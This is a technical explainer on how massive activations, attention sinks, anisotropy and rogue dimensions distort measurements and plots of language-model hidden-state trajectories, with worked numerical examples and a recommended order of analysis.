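# Hidden-state trajectories of language models: how extreme values, anisotropy and projection plots distort them

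## What it means to treat generated text as a path

A hidden-state trajectory is the sequence of internal vectors that a language model computes as it writes a text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next token. Each vector gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. Joining these points in the order of the text represents the text as a path with a length, a direction and bends.

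Researchers study such lines to learn how models reason, how they respond to harder problems and whether their behaviour is chaotic. But the shape of a line can also result from a few enormous values, from all the points lying far from the origin, or from how a plotting method reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most follow a similar plan, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out for the widely copied Llama family. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and a table supplies a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the token itself and those before it, while the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Neither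 block replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + F(\text{norm}(h_{\text{old}}))$$

Here $F$ is the block, and "norm" is a rescaling that brings the vector to a fixed length before the block uses it. The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. Course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A hidden state is the value of $h$ for one token after one layer. After the last layer, the model normalizes $h$ once more and turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

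Each block only adds to the residual stream, so a huge value from an early layer stays there until a later layer adds its opposite. Each block also works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so the raw distance between two hidden states includes differences in length that the next block never receives.

### Token paths and layer paths

The hidden states of a text form a grid, with tokens running across and layers running down. A token path stays at one layer and moves along the tokens, while a layer path stays at one token and moves down through the layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call these horizontal and vertical trajectories. "Trajectory" on its own means the token path.

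Papers apply the same formulas to layer paths and token paths, so the two are easy to mix up. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, measure turning angles along a layer path. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measure directness along a token path. A finding about one kind of path is weak evidence about the other. A step on a layer path is exactly what that layer's two blocks added to the stream, while a step on a token path is the difference between two tokens' states, which the analyst calculates and the model may never compute. All layer paths in a model have the same number of steps, but a token path grows with the answer, and Gjølbye and colleagues stress that this extra length alone makes token paths come out less direct.

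The next point on a token path also does not follow from the current point alone. Attention draws on all the earlier tokens, so two texts could pass through almost the same hidden state and then diverge. Jaca and colleagues conclude from their measurements that a single hidden state does not capture the state of the whole system.

Some papers use coarser paths. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) keeps one hidden state per conversation turn, taken at the last token of the user's message. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning as a smooth flow and records one point per reasoning step.

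*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) records a token path in two passes. The model first generates its answer, then processes the prompt and answer together, and the second pass yields one final-layer vector per token. The path begins at the last token of the prompt, so an answer of $T$ tokens gives $T+1$ points. That starting point belongs in the path because the model predicts the first token of its answer from it. The model also predicts each later token from the vector one position before it, so an analyst who labels points with words can easily be off by one.

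The same paper stores its states as 16-bit numbers and converts them to 32 bits before calculating. This is sensible because the 16-bit format cannot hold numbers above 65,504, and squaring any value above about 256 exceeds that limit.

The choice of layer can change how well a path appears to keep its direction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) measured this in a 12-layer model as it processed stories. At layer 6 the score fell from 0.44 to 0.10 within one step, close to the score for random directions. At the final layer it stayed at 0.54 for every number of steps tried.

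### Measuring a path

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates: $\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. The Euclidean distance between two points is the norm of their difference, $\|a-b\|$. Cosine similarity compares directions as seen from the origin and ignores length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

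For a path $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_T$, a step is the difference between consecutive points, $s_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The path length $L$ is the sum of the step lengths. Directness is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the path length, $\|h_T - h_0\| / L$. It equals 1 for a straight path that never doubles back and 0 for a path that returns to its start. The turning angle at a point is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity.

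Take three points in two dimensions: $h_0 = (3,4)$, $h_1 = (6,8)$ and $h_2 = (10,5)$.

- The norms are 5, 10 and $\sqrt{125} \approx 11.18$.
- The first two points lie 5 apart, yet their cosine similarity is $(18+32)/(5 \times 10) = 1$, because both lie on one line from the origin. For $h_0$ and $h_2$ it is $(30+20)/(5 \times 11.18) \approx 0.89$.
- The steps are $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$, each of length 5, so the path length is 10.
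- The straight line from start to end is $(7,1)$, of length $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, which gives a directness of about 0.71.
- The product of the steps is $12 - 12 = 0$, so the turning angle is 90°.

Leaving out the middle point raises the directness to 1. Sampling therefore affects directness. Gjølbye and colleagues keep every tenth token, and the path through those points cannot be longer than the path through all of them.

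The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports path length divided by straight-line distance, the inverse of directness, so larger values mean a more roundabout path. *Geometry of Divergence* uses the word "curvature" for the cosine of the turning angle, which is highest when the path does not bend. Gjølbye and colleagues use Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. In the example, that radius is 3.54 and the curvature is 0.28. Doubling every coordinate halves the Menger curvature but leaves the turning angle at 90°, so the two measures can differ on which of two paths bends more.

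Plotting requires a further reduction, from thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, and plots usually show the first two. t-SNE places the points on a page so that those close together in the full space tend to stay close, but it does little to preserve larger distances. UMAP also tends to keep nearby points close, and it works from a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours.

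### What researchers hope to read from the path

Researchers mostly hope to find shapes in these paths. A smooth curve might mean that reasoning unfolds continuously, and converging paths might mean that different wordings lead to the same conclusion. Loops might show a model returning to earlier ideas, and clusters might mark topics or stages of an argument.

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos, the property of a system in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially while the motion stays within bounds. They made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose hidden states have 1,536 dimensions. The software always picked the most likely token, so there was no random sampling. In roughly 90% of pairs, the two paths stayed close, and sometimes moved closer, until the runs produced different tokens, when the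 distance between them jumped. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as strong sensitivity to initial conditions, though they also report that exponential curves fitted the growth poorly and that they could not estimate a robust overall rate of divergence. The jump is weaker evidence of chaos than it appears, because texts with different words have different hidden states whether or not the system is chaotic.

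The paper also plotted when a path came back near an earlier position. Some of the plots had regular grids, which came from answers written as lists or repeated templates. These loops were real, but they reflected the layout of the text.

The paper takes agreement across several distance measures as a sign that the patterns belong to the model. But all of these measures are applied to the same hidden states, so the same extreme values affect them all. The comparison with sentence vectors from a separate encoder is the better check, since the encoder does not share the model's internal quirks.

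### Four things that are easily confused

A massive activation is a single value at one token and in one dimension. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. They found such values mostly at the first token and at punctuation or other tokens with little meaning.

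Outlier features and rogue dimensions are both whole dimensions, identified across many tokens, but a dimension can be one without being the other. Dettmers and colleagues define an outlier feature as a dimension that exceeds 6.0 in magnitude at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues required dimensions to meet this definition on more than 90 of 100 texts, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them held massive activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) define rogue dimensions as the few that dominate cosine similarity or distance because their values are far from zero or vary far more than those of other dimensions.

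An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. Sinks and massive activations often occur at the same token, but in 2026 experiments, Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the model's normalization, and the sinks remained. A map of attention weights therefore can't replace direct examination of the hidden states.

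Anisotropy describes the whole cloud of points. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. In the last layer of GPT-2 that average was close to 1, as if all the vectors lay in a narrow cone. Other researchers use the word to mean that most of the variance lies in a few directions. Moving the entire cloud changes average cosine similarity but not a variance-based score, as Meyer and Buys (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*.

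A model can be anisotropic in one of the two senses and not the other. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But it took 3,477 principal components to account for 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B, and only 2 in Qwen3-8B.

Papers name extreme values inconsistently, so a paper's definition matters more than the label it uses. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a table that lists "activation spikes", "token-wise outliers" and "residual-state peaks" as other names for massive activations. One of the papers in the table uses "outlier" both for single extreme values and for whole dimensions.

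The three-point path shows why the distinctions matter. Each altered version below keeps the shape of the original in its first two coordinates.

| Change | Cosine of $h_0$ and $h_2$ | Path length | Directness | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 10 | 0.71 | 90° |
| Shared offset: add 100 to every first coordinate | 1.00 | 10 | 0.71 | 90° |
| One high-variance dimension: add a third coordinate of 0, 50, 0 | 0.89 | 100.5 | 0.07 | 172° |
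| One massive activation: add a third coordinate of 1,000, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 1,005 | 0.995 | 90° |

A shared offset distorts the cosine but not the path measures, because subtracting one point from the next removes the offset. The high-variance dimension makes a right-angled bend look like a near reversal, and the massive activation makes the path look almost straight. The table has no row for an attention sink because the term describes attention weights, not a coordinate of the hidden state.

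### The order of work

The analyst first records the states, noting the model, the layer, the first and last token and any sampling, then looks for tokens with extreme values, and only then looks for dominant dimensions. The order matters because one massive activation can make its dimension look dominant. If one token in a thousand has a value of 2,600 in some dimension and the rest are near zero, that dimension has a standard deviation of about 82, whereas the median magnitude in a model such as LLaMA2-7B is 0.2.

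Once analysts understand the tokens and dimensions, they can choose a normalization for a stated reason and then measure lengths, angles and distances. They plot the path after measuring it, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the dimensions and can suggest shapes that the full path lacks. Finally, they run the same procedure, with the same normalization and plotting settings, on artificial or scrambled paths that lack the claimed structure, to test whether the result appears there too.

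## Finding the tokens with extreme values and deciding whether to keep them

In the middle layers of most language models, a few tokens have hidden states with norms tens or hundreds of times larger than the rest. These tokens usually include the first one, and can include full stops, newlines and, in some reasoning models, tokens thousands of positions into the answer. One such token can determine a path's directness or the main axis of a plot, so the analyst has to find these tokens before measuring or plotting the trajectory.

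Two groups did much of the work on this subject. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations in 2024, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced their origin in 2026.

### Where the values sit and what they do

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the four largest activation magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. All four meet the criterion for a massive activation, which is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The fifth-largest, 157, does not meet it, and the hundredth-largest is only about 11.

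The group then ran several models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The massive values always fell in the same few dimensions, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. The tokens that carried them differed between models:

- only the first token, in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2
- the first token and the first full stop or newline, in LLaMA2-7B and its chat version
- the first token, delimiters such as full stops, commas and newlines, and words with little meaning such as "and" and "of", in LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2

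In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. A path recorded after the last layer can therefore look normal even when the path for the same text at layer 15 contains them.

To learn what the massive values do, the group changed them while the model was running. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. When the group instead set the massive values to their average over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 on one test set and accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points.

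The model needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, which is the main reason to leave them out of a path meant to describe it. They are also nearly constant only relative to their own size. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 between texts. That is less than 6% of the average, but about seven times the total length of an ordinary hidden state in this model, which is about 19. The distance between the first tokens of two texts can therefore consist almost entirely of variation in a value that the model uses as a constant.

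### How an early layer creates them

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the values to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks. In Llama models, a feed-forward block computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them together. For the few output dimensions that spike, the result is close to

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k \, (s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so nothing happens. A token that lines up with $s$ gets an enormous output. The spiking dimensions share nearly the same $s$, which is why they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. The values then stay in the residual stream until one or more late blocks cancel them.

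The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own state, whatever text follows. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how later blocks can recognise this position. An attention output is a weighted average of vectors. If these have length 1 and each has a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common direction, the expected squared length of the average is

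$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

where the $p_i$ are the attention weights. The first token has a single weight of 1, so its output keeps the full length of 1. A later token spreads its attention, and the parts that differ between the vectors partly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, without a start marker, the average length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64.

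Delimiters reach the same state as the first token, but in a different way. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, many early attention heads at a full stop or newline put most of their weight on that token itself. This isolates the delimiter from the context, much as the first token is isolated by its position.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same abrupt start in Qwen3-4B, where the extreme values emerge at layer 7. The model has no special start marker, but the first token of each text still took on extreme values. After layer 7, that token's state kept almost the same direction across different inputs.

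### How they attract attention

The normalization before each block turns an extreme token into a nearly fixed vector. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and apart from learned scaling factors, normalization gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. If the first token's hidden state holds the two largest values, 2,622 and 1,547, its length is about 3,044, and normalization shrinks the two values to 55 and 33. A typical value of 0.2 in the same state shrinks to 0.004, whereas in an ordinary state of length 19 it would become 0.67. The first token's own content therefore reaches the next block at about 1/160 the strength of an ordinary token's.

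An attention head scores each available token by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector. The normalized state of an extreme token hardly varies, so its key hardly varies either. In the heads that form sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the other keys. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while the scores for extreme tokens were slightly positive. Because the attention formula exponentiates the scores, this gap gives the extreme tokens most of the weight. They then contribute nearly the same vector at every position.

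### Why dropping the first token is not enough

Many analysts discard the first token and keep the rest. This removes the tokens with extreme values in LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B, it leaves one such token in the trajectory, the first full stop or newline, and in Mixtral-8x7B it leaves many more.

Removing the start marker from the input is a different operation. It often fails, and a fix that works on one model may not work on another. Peng and colleagues measured the percentage of attention heads that put more than 30% of their weight on the first position. From the third layer of Llama-3.1-8B onward, this was 95.39% with the marker and 95.35% without it, because whichever token came first received that attention instead. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, removing the marker cut the percentage over all layers from 87% to 2%.

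Tokens with extreme values can also appear far into generated reasoning. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model as it solved competition mathematics. The first three tokens were extreme from the early layers, and two of them belonged to the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. In one answer, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became attention sinks too. Their hidden states grew to at least ten times the average length and pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's.

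These tokens, called secondary sinks, can occur anywhere in an answer. They usually carry little meaning and remain sinks for between 2 and 22 layers. A middle-layer feed-forward block produces the large vector, though the future sinks already form a separate cluster by layer 19. Tests on 11 model families also found secondary sinks in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ and the mathematical versions of the first two. They were weak or absent in small base models and more prominent after training on large amounts of mathematics. Analysts are therefore most likely to encounter them in long reasoning traces from Qwen-based models, which trajectory studies often use.

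A summary over all delimiters can miss the extreme ones. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline has massive values, so a median over all full stops and newlines would look normal. The analyst needs the maximum as well as the median.

### Newer designs can remove sinks, large values or both

Several newer designs give a head with nothing relevant to read an alternative to a sink.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so the head can contribute almost nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15-billion-parameter models with and without such gates. The best version cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that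 Alibaba has since used this gate in Qwen3-Next. They also found that the first token comes to dominate the representations during training without the gate, but much less with it.

A sink logit is a learned number that takes up part of the attention weight without belonging to any token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head one. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ as

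$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

where the $s_{ij}$ are the ordinary scores and $b$ is the sink logit. If ten tokens each score −2 and $b$ is 2, the tokens together receive about 15% of the weight, and the other 85% contributes nothing to the output. In models of 10 to 350 million parameters, Wang found that mechanisms controlled by the query, such as this one, removed the sink. A gate that depended only on the vector being read left it in place.

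Sinks and large values often disappear together, but each can occur without the other. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. Their sink ratio is based on how many attention heads concentrate on a sink, while Qiu and colleagues report the share of attention on the first token. The percentages in the table are therefore comparable only within each study.

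| Study | Design | Sink measure | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| | Extra normalization of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| | Bounded function in place of normalization | 61.0% | 153 |
| | Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| | Gate that depends on the current hidden state | 4.5% | 202 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Standard | 46.7% | 1,053 |
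| | Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| | Gate on the vectors being read | 29.7% | 125 |

The bounded function removed nearly all of the large values while the sinks grew stronger. Training only on late positions weakened the sinks but increased the largest value tenfold. Extreme values may therefore be present even when an attention map shows no sinks.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that a small GPT-2 model developed no massive activations when trained with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, but still developed them when trained with an extra sink token at the start of the text.

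In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) failed to reproduce the effect of gating in models of about one million parameters. This is weak evidence about large models, since the effect may need scale. The paper also describes Kimi K3, a model in which 69 of 93 layers use a form of attention without the usual weights and the other 24 use gated attention. Kimi K3 also replaces the residual stream's running sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. An early spike therefore need not persist through the later layers, and the analyst has to specify which vector counts as the hidden state.

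### One long vector forces a dominant direction

A path's hidden states can form the rows of a matrix, one row per token. For any direction, the squares of the rows' components along it add up to the part of the total squared length in that direction. The largest such sum over all directions is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the matrix's largest singular value.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one long row is enough to make this value dominate. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the first state and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then

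$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof is short. Along the direction of the first state, that state contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, and the best direction can't do worse. With $c = M/R$, the share of the total squared length in the leading direction is at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

The result also limits the entropy, which measures how evenly the squared length spreads over directions. If $p_j$ is the share in direction $j$ and the matrix has rank $r$, then for a dominant first state

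$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j \;\le\; -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

We can estimate the strength of the effect from the LLaMA2-7B values. If ordinary coordinates follow a bell curve, a median magnitude of 0.2 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 4,096 such coordinates, a state has a length of about 19. Our example is a text of 1,000 tokens whose first state holds the two largest values.

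- $M = 2622^2 + 1547^2 \approx 9.27$ million.
- $R = 999 \times 19^2 \approx 0.36$ million.
- The ratio $c$ is about 26.
- Even if the other states are all perpendicular to the first ($\alpha = 0$), one direction holds at least 96% of the squared length.
- The entropy is at most about 0.6 bits. The other 999 states alone could have up to 9.96 bits.

The first token's squared length is about 25,000 times that of an ordinary token, so even in a text of 10,000 tokens it accounts for about 72% of the total squared length. Subtracting the average state, as PCA does, also does little to reduce the spike. The average of 1,000 states contains only a thousandth of the spike, so subtracting it lowers the value of 2,622 by less than 3.

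In the example, the direction describes only one row of the matrix, so the result doesn't show that the model compresses its reasoning into one dimension. The other 999 states could still be widely spread, which an analyst can check by removing that row and repeating the analysis.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the explanation by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start token in LLaMA3 8B. The length of that token's hidden state normally grows to at least a hundred times that of the others, but after the removal it stayed within twice theirs. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. The paper plots normalized entropies, so the entropy figures are not on the same scale as those in the worked example. In models that build their large values in several stages, such as Pythia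 410M and Qwen2 7B, removing one stage only partly reduced the compression.

This is compatible with the evidence that sinks can exist without large values, because the experiments tested different things. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues disabled a mechanism in a trained model whose attention heads had adapted to it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained new models under different conditions, and those models formed sinks by other means.

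### What one token does to length, directness and turning

The same example shows how much the start token changes the path measures. Suppose the ordinary states are independent random vectors of length 19, so that the path has no structure. Because these vectors are nearly perpendicular, each step between them is about $19\sqrt{2} \approx 27$ long.

The 999 ordinary tokens form a path about 26,800 long. Its two ends are about 27 apart, so the directness is about 0.001. Adding the start token makes both the first step and the straight line from start to end about 3,044 long. The path length grows to about 29,900 and the directness to about 0.10, a hundred times higher, even though the path through the ordinary tokens has no structure.

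A spike in the middle of a path doesn't move the endpoints, but it changes the path's length and turning angles. Suppose the state at a full stop includes the values 802 and 477, which give it a length of about 933. The path goes out to this point and back, so two steps of about 27 become two steps of about 933, and the path's total length rises by about 7%.

| | Token before | Full stop | Token after |
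|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle without the spike | 120° | 120° | 120° |
| Turning angle with the spike | 91° | 178° | 91° |

The three angles have the same average in both rows, so a mean turning angle for the whole path would not reveal the spike at all, but a plot of turning around sentence ends would show a sharp, regular pattern. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance is just as sensitive to the spike's position. For three successive points, it is about 2 if all are ordinary, about 70 if the spike is in the middle, and 1.03 if the spike is last.

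*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that trajectory curvature in Qwen3-4B rises just before a sentence boundary, falls to a minimum at the sentence-final word and then recovers. The paper interprets this as a brief straightening of the path, but extreme values near the boundary could also cause a rise and fall. Shi and colleagues found Qwen3-4B's massive activations consistently at the first token, which is evidence against this explanation. However, Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in the Qwen3 family at tokens with little meaning. Recomputing the curve without any extreme tokens near the boundaries would directly test whether they cause the pattern.

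### Flagging tokens and reporting the result

The first step is to plot the norm (length) of the hidden state for every token at every layer, on a logarithmic scale. The plot should include the prompt and the chat template, because the last prompt token, where some paths begin, may be a template token or a newline. It should also cover several texts and the full length of the longest answers, because a secondary sink at position 9,530 would not appear in a plot of the first few hundred tokens. A t-SNE plot can't replace this one, because it can place an extreme token among ordinary ones.

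A reasonable rule is to flag a token at a given layer if its hidden state is more than ten times the median length, or if any of its values meets the criterion for a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B the two thresholds nearly coincide, because a value of 200 is 1,000 times the median magnitude and makes the whole state about ten times the ordinary length. If the same dimension is large at every token, flagging tokens won't help, and the problem requires a search for dominant dimensions instead.

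Wong and colleagues classify a token as a sink if its hidden state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's state. This rule could flag ordinary tokens in a model like Qwen3-8B, where Holmström and colleagues reported an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between randomly chosen states, so it should be combined with a test of the state's length.

The other rule uses attention. In *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues define a sink as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average by some multiple, such as 1,000 times. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so tokens receive a total of 1 on average, and no token in a text of $L$ tokens can receive more than $L$. At 1,000 times the average, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't contain a sink. Even a first token that receives 46.7% of all attention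 would qualify only in texts longer than about 2,100 tokens.

The analyst should choose the rule for flagging extreme tokens before looking at the result, then report how many tokens it flagged, where they were, and every measurement with and without them. If the measurements agree, the extreme tokens did not cause the finding. Otherwise, the analyst should describe it as a finding about those tokens.

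When the analyst leaves out a token in the middle of a path, joining its two neighbours creates a step that spans two tokens and may be longer than a normal step. For average step length and turning angle, it is safer to split the path there and drop the two steps and three angles that involve the flagged token. Directness needs one continuous path, so the analyst has to join the neighbours and report this. If the flagged token is an endpoint, the nearest unflagged token replaces it.

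Studies of how sinks form, or of whether harder problems produce more of them, need to keep the flagged tokens. Even a study of the text should compare the number of flagged tokens between its groups, because longer answers can contain more secondary sinks. Those extra sinks alone could produce a difference in path length between easy and hard problems.

Keeping or dropping a token here means choosing which saved vectors enter a calculation. Changing the input or the model's values during a run is a different experiment, and it rarely produces the original path with only one point removed.

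| Action | Effect on the model | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the saved state out of the calculation | None | The extreme point disappears and all others stay the same |
| Delete the start marker from the input | Later states can change, and in Llama models the next token becomes the sink | An extreme point usually remains |
| Set the massive values to zero during the run | LLaMA2-7B stops working | Every later state comes from a broken model |
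| Set the massive values to their average during the run | Almost none | The extreme point remains |

Later tokens attended to the flagged token while the model was running, so their states still include what they received from it even when its own state is left out of the path. A path without flagged tokens therefore shows how the remaining states lie relative to one another in the normal model, but not how the model would behave without its sinks.

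## Finding the dimensions that dominate similarity and distance

Even after the analyst excludes the extreme tokens, one or two dimensions can determine a result that should depend on thousands. A dimension can have a large value at every token, which shifts the cloud of hidden states away from the origin. A dimension can also vary far more than the others, which stretches the cloud. A shift distorts cosine similarity, and a stretch also distorts distances and steps. The usual test for anisotropy, the average cosine between random tokens, detects only the shift.

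### From a narrow cone to single dimensions

In 2019, Ethayarajh applied that test to every layer of the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. Any other comparison has to allow for this baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from each score, and suggested that high anisotropy is inherent in the way these models add context to words, or at least a by-product of it.

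Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates produce the high average. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so it splits exactly:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged each dimension's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, then divided it by the average cosine to get that dimension's share. All four of their transformers have 768 dimensions, so an equal share would be 0.13%.

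| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors, no dimension contributed more than 11% of the average cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most in each transformer, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer. The narrow cone in these models therefore comes mostly from a few dimensions.

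### The XLNet case

XLNet shows how a single dimension can do this. According to Timkey and van Schijndel, dimension 667 has an average value of 180. The other 767 dimensions have an average of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If dimension 667 is constant, the expected cosine between two unrelated tokens follows directly:

- Dimension 667 contributes $180^2 = 32{,}400$ to the squared length of each state.
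- The others together contribute $767 \times (0.77^2 + 0.084^2) \approx 460$.
- The product of two unrelated states is about $32{,}400 + 767 \times 0.084^2 \approx 32{,}405$.
- The cosine is about $32{,}405 / 32{,}860 \approx 0.986$.

The other 767 dimensions contain everything that distinguishes one word from another, but they can barely change the cosine similarity. It is 1 if two tokens have the same values in all of these dimensions, and still 0.972 if the values are exactly opposite.

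The calculated 0.986 is close to the measured 0.981, but the two may describe different layers. The paper gives the mean of 180 for the final layer, layer 12, whereas 0.981 is the average cosine for layer 11. The average for layer 12 is only 0.884. Either the mean comes from layer 11, or dimension 667 is far from constant in layer 12. If about one token in 20 had a value near zero in that dimension, the average cosine would fall to 0.884.

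### Which pairs look similar

A high average would matter little if the small differences between cosines still ranked the pairs correctly. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel calculated the cosines of all their pairs, deleted the dimensions with the largest shares and recalculated them. After one dimension was deleted, the new cosines explained 2.8% of the variance in the original ones in layer 12 of XLNet and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. The pairs that looked most similar before the deletion were mostly not the ones that looked most similar after it.

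In layer 12 of GPT-2, several dimensions dominate together. Deleting one left 81.9% of the variance explained, and deleting more left 23.2%. The paper gives the same figures for three and five deleted dimensions in every transformer, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

The same test on Euclidean distance ranks dimensions by variance. In layer 12 of BERT, distances computed without the highest-variance dimension still explained 99% of the variance in the original distances, whereas cosine similarities after one deletion explained only 21% of the variance in the original similarities. A single dimension can therefore dominate cosine similarity in a layer where none dominates Euclidean distance.

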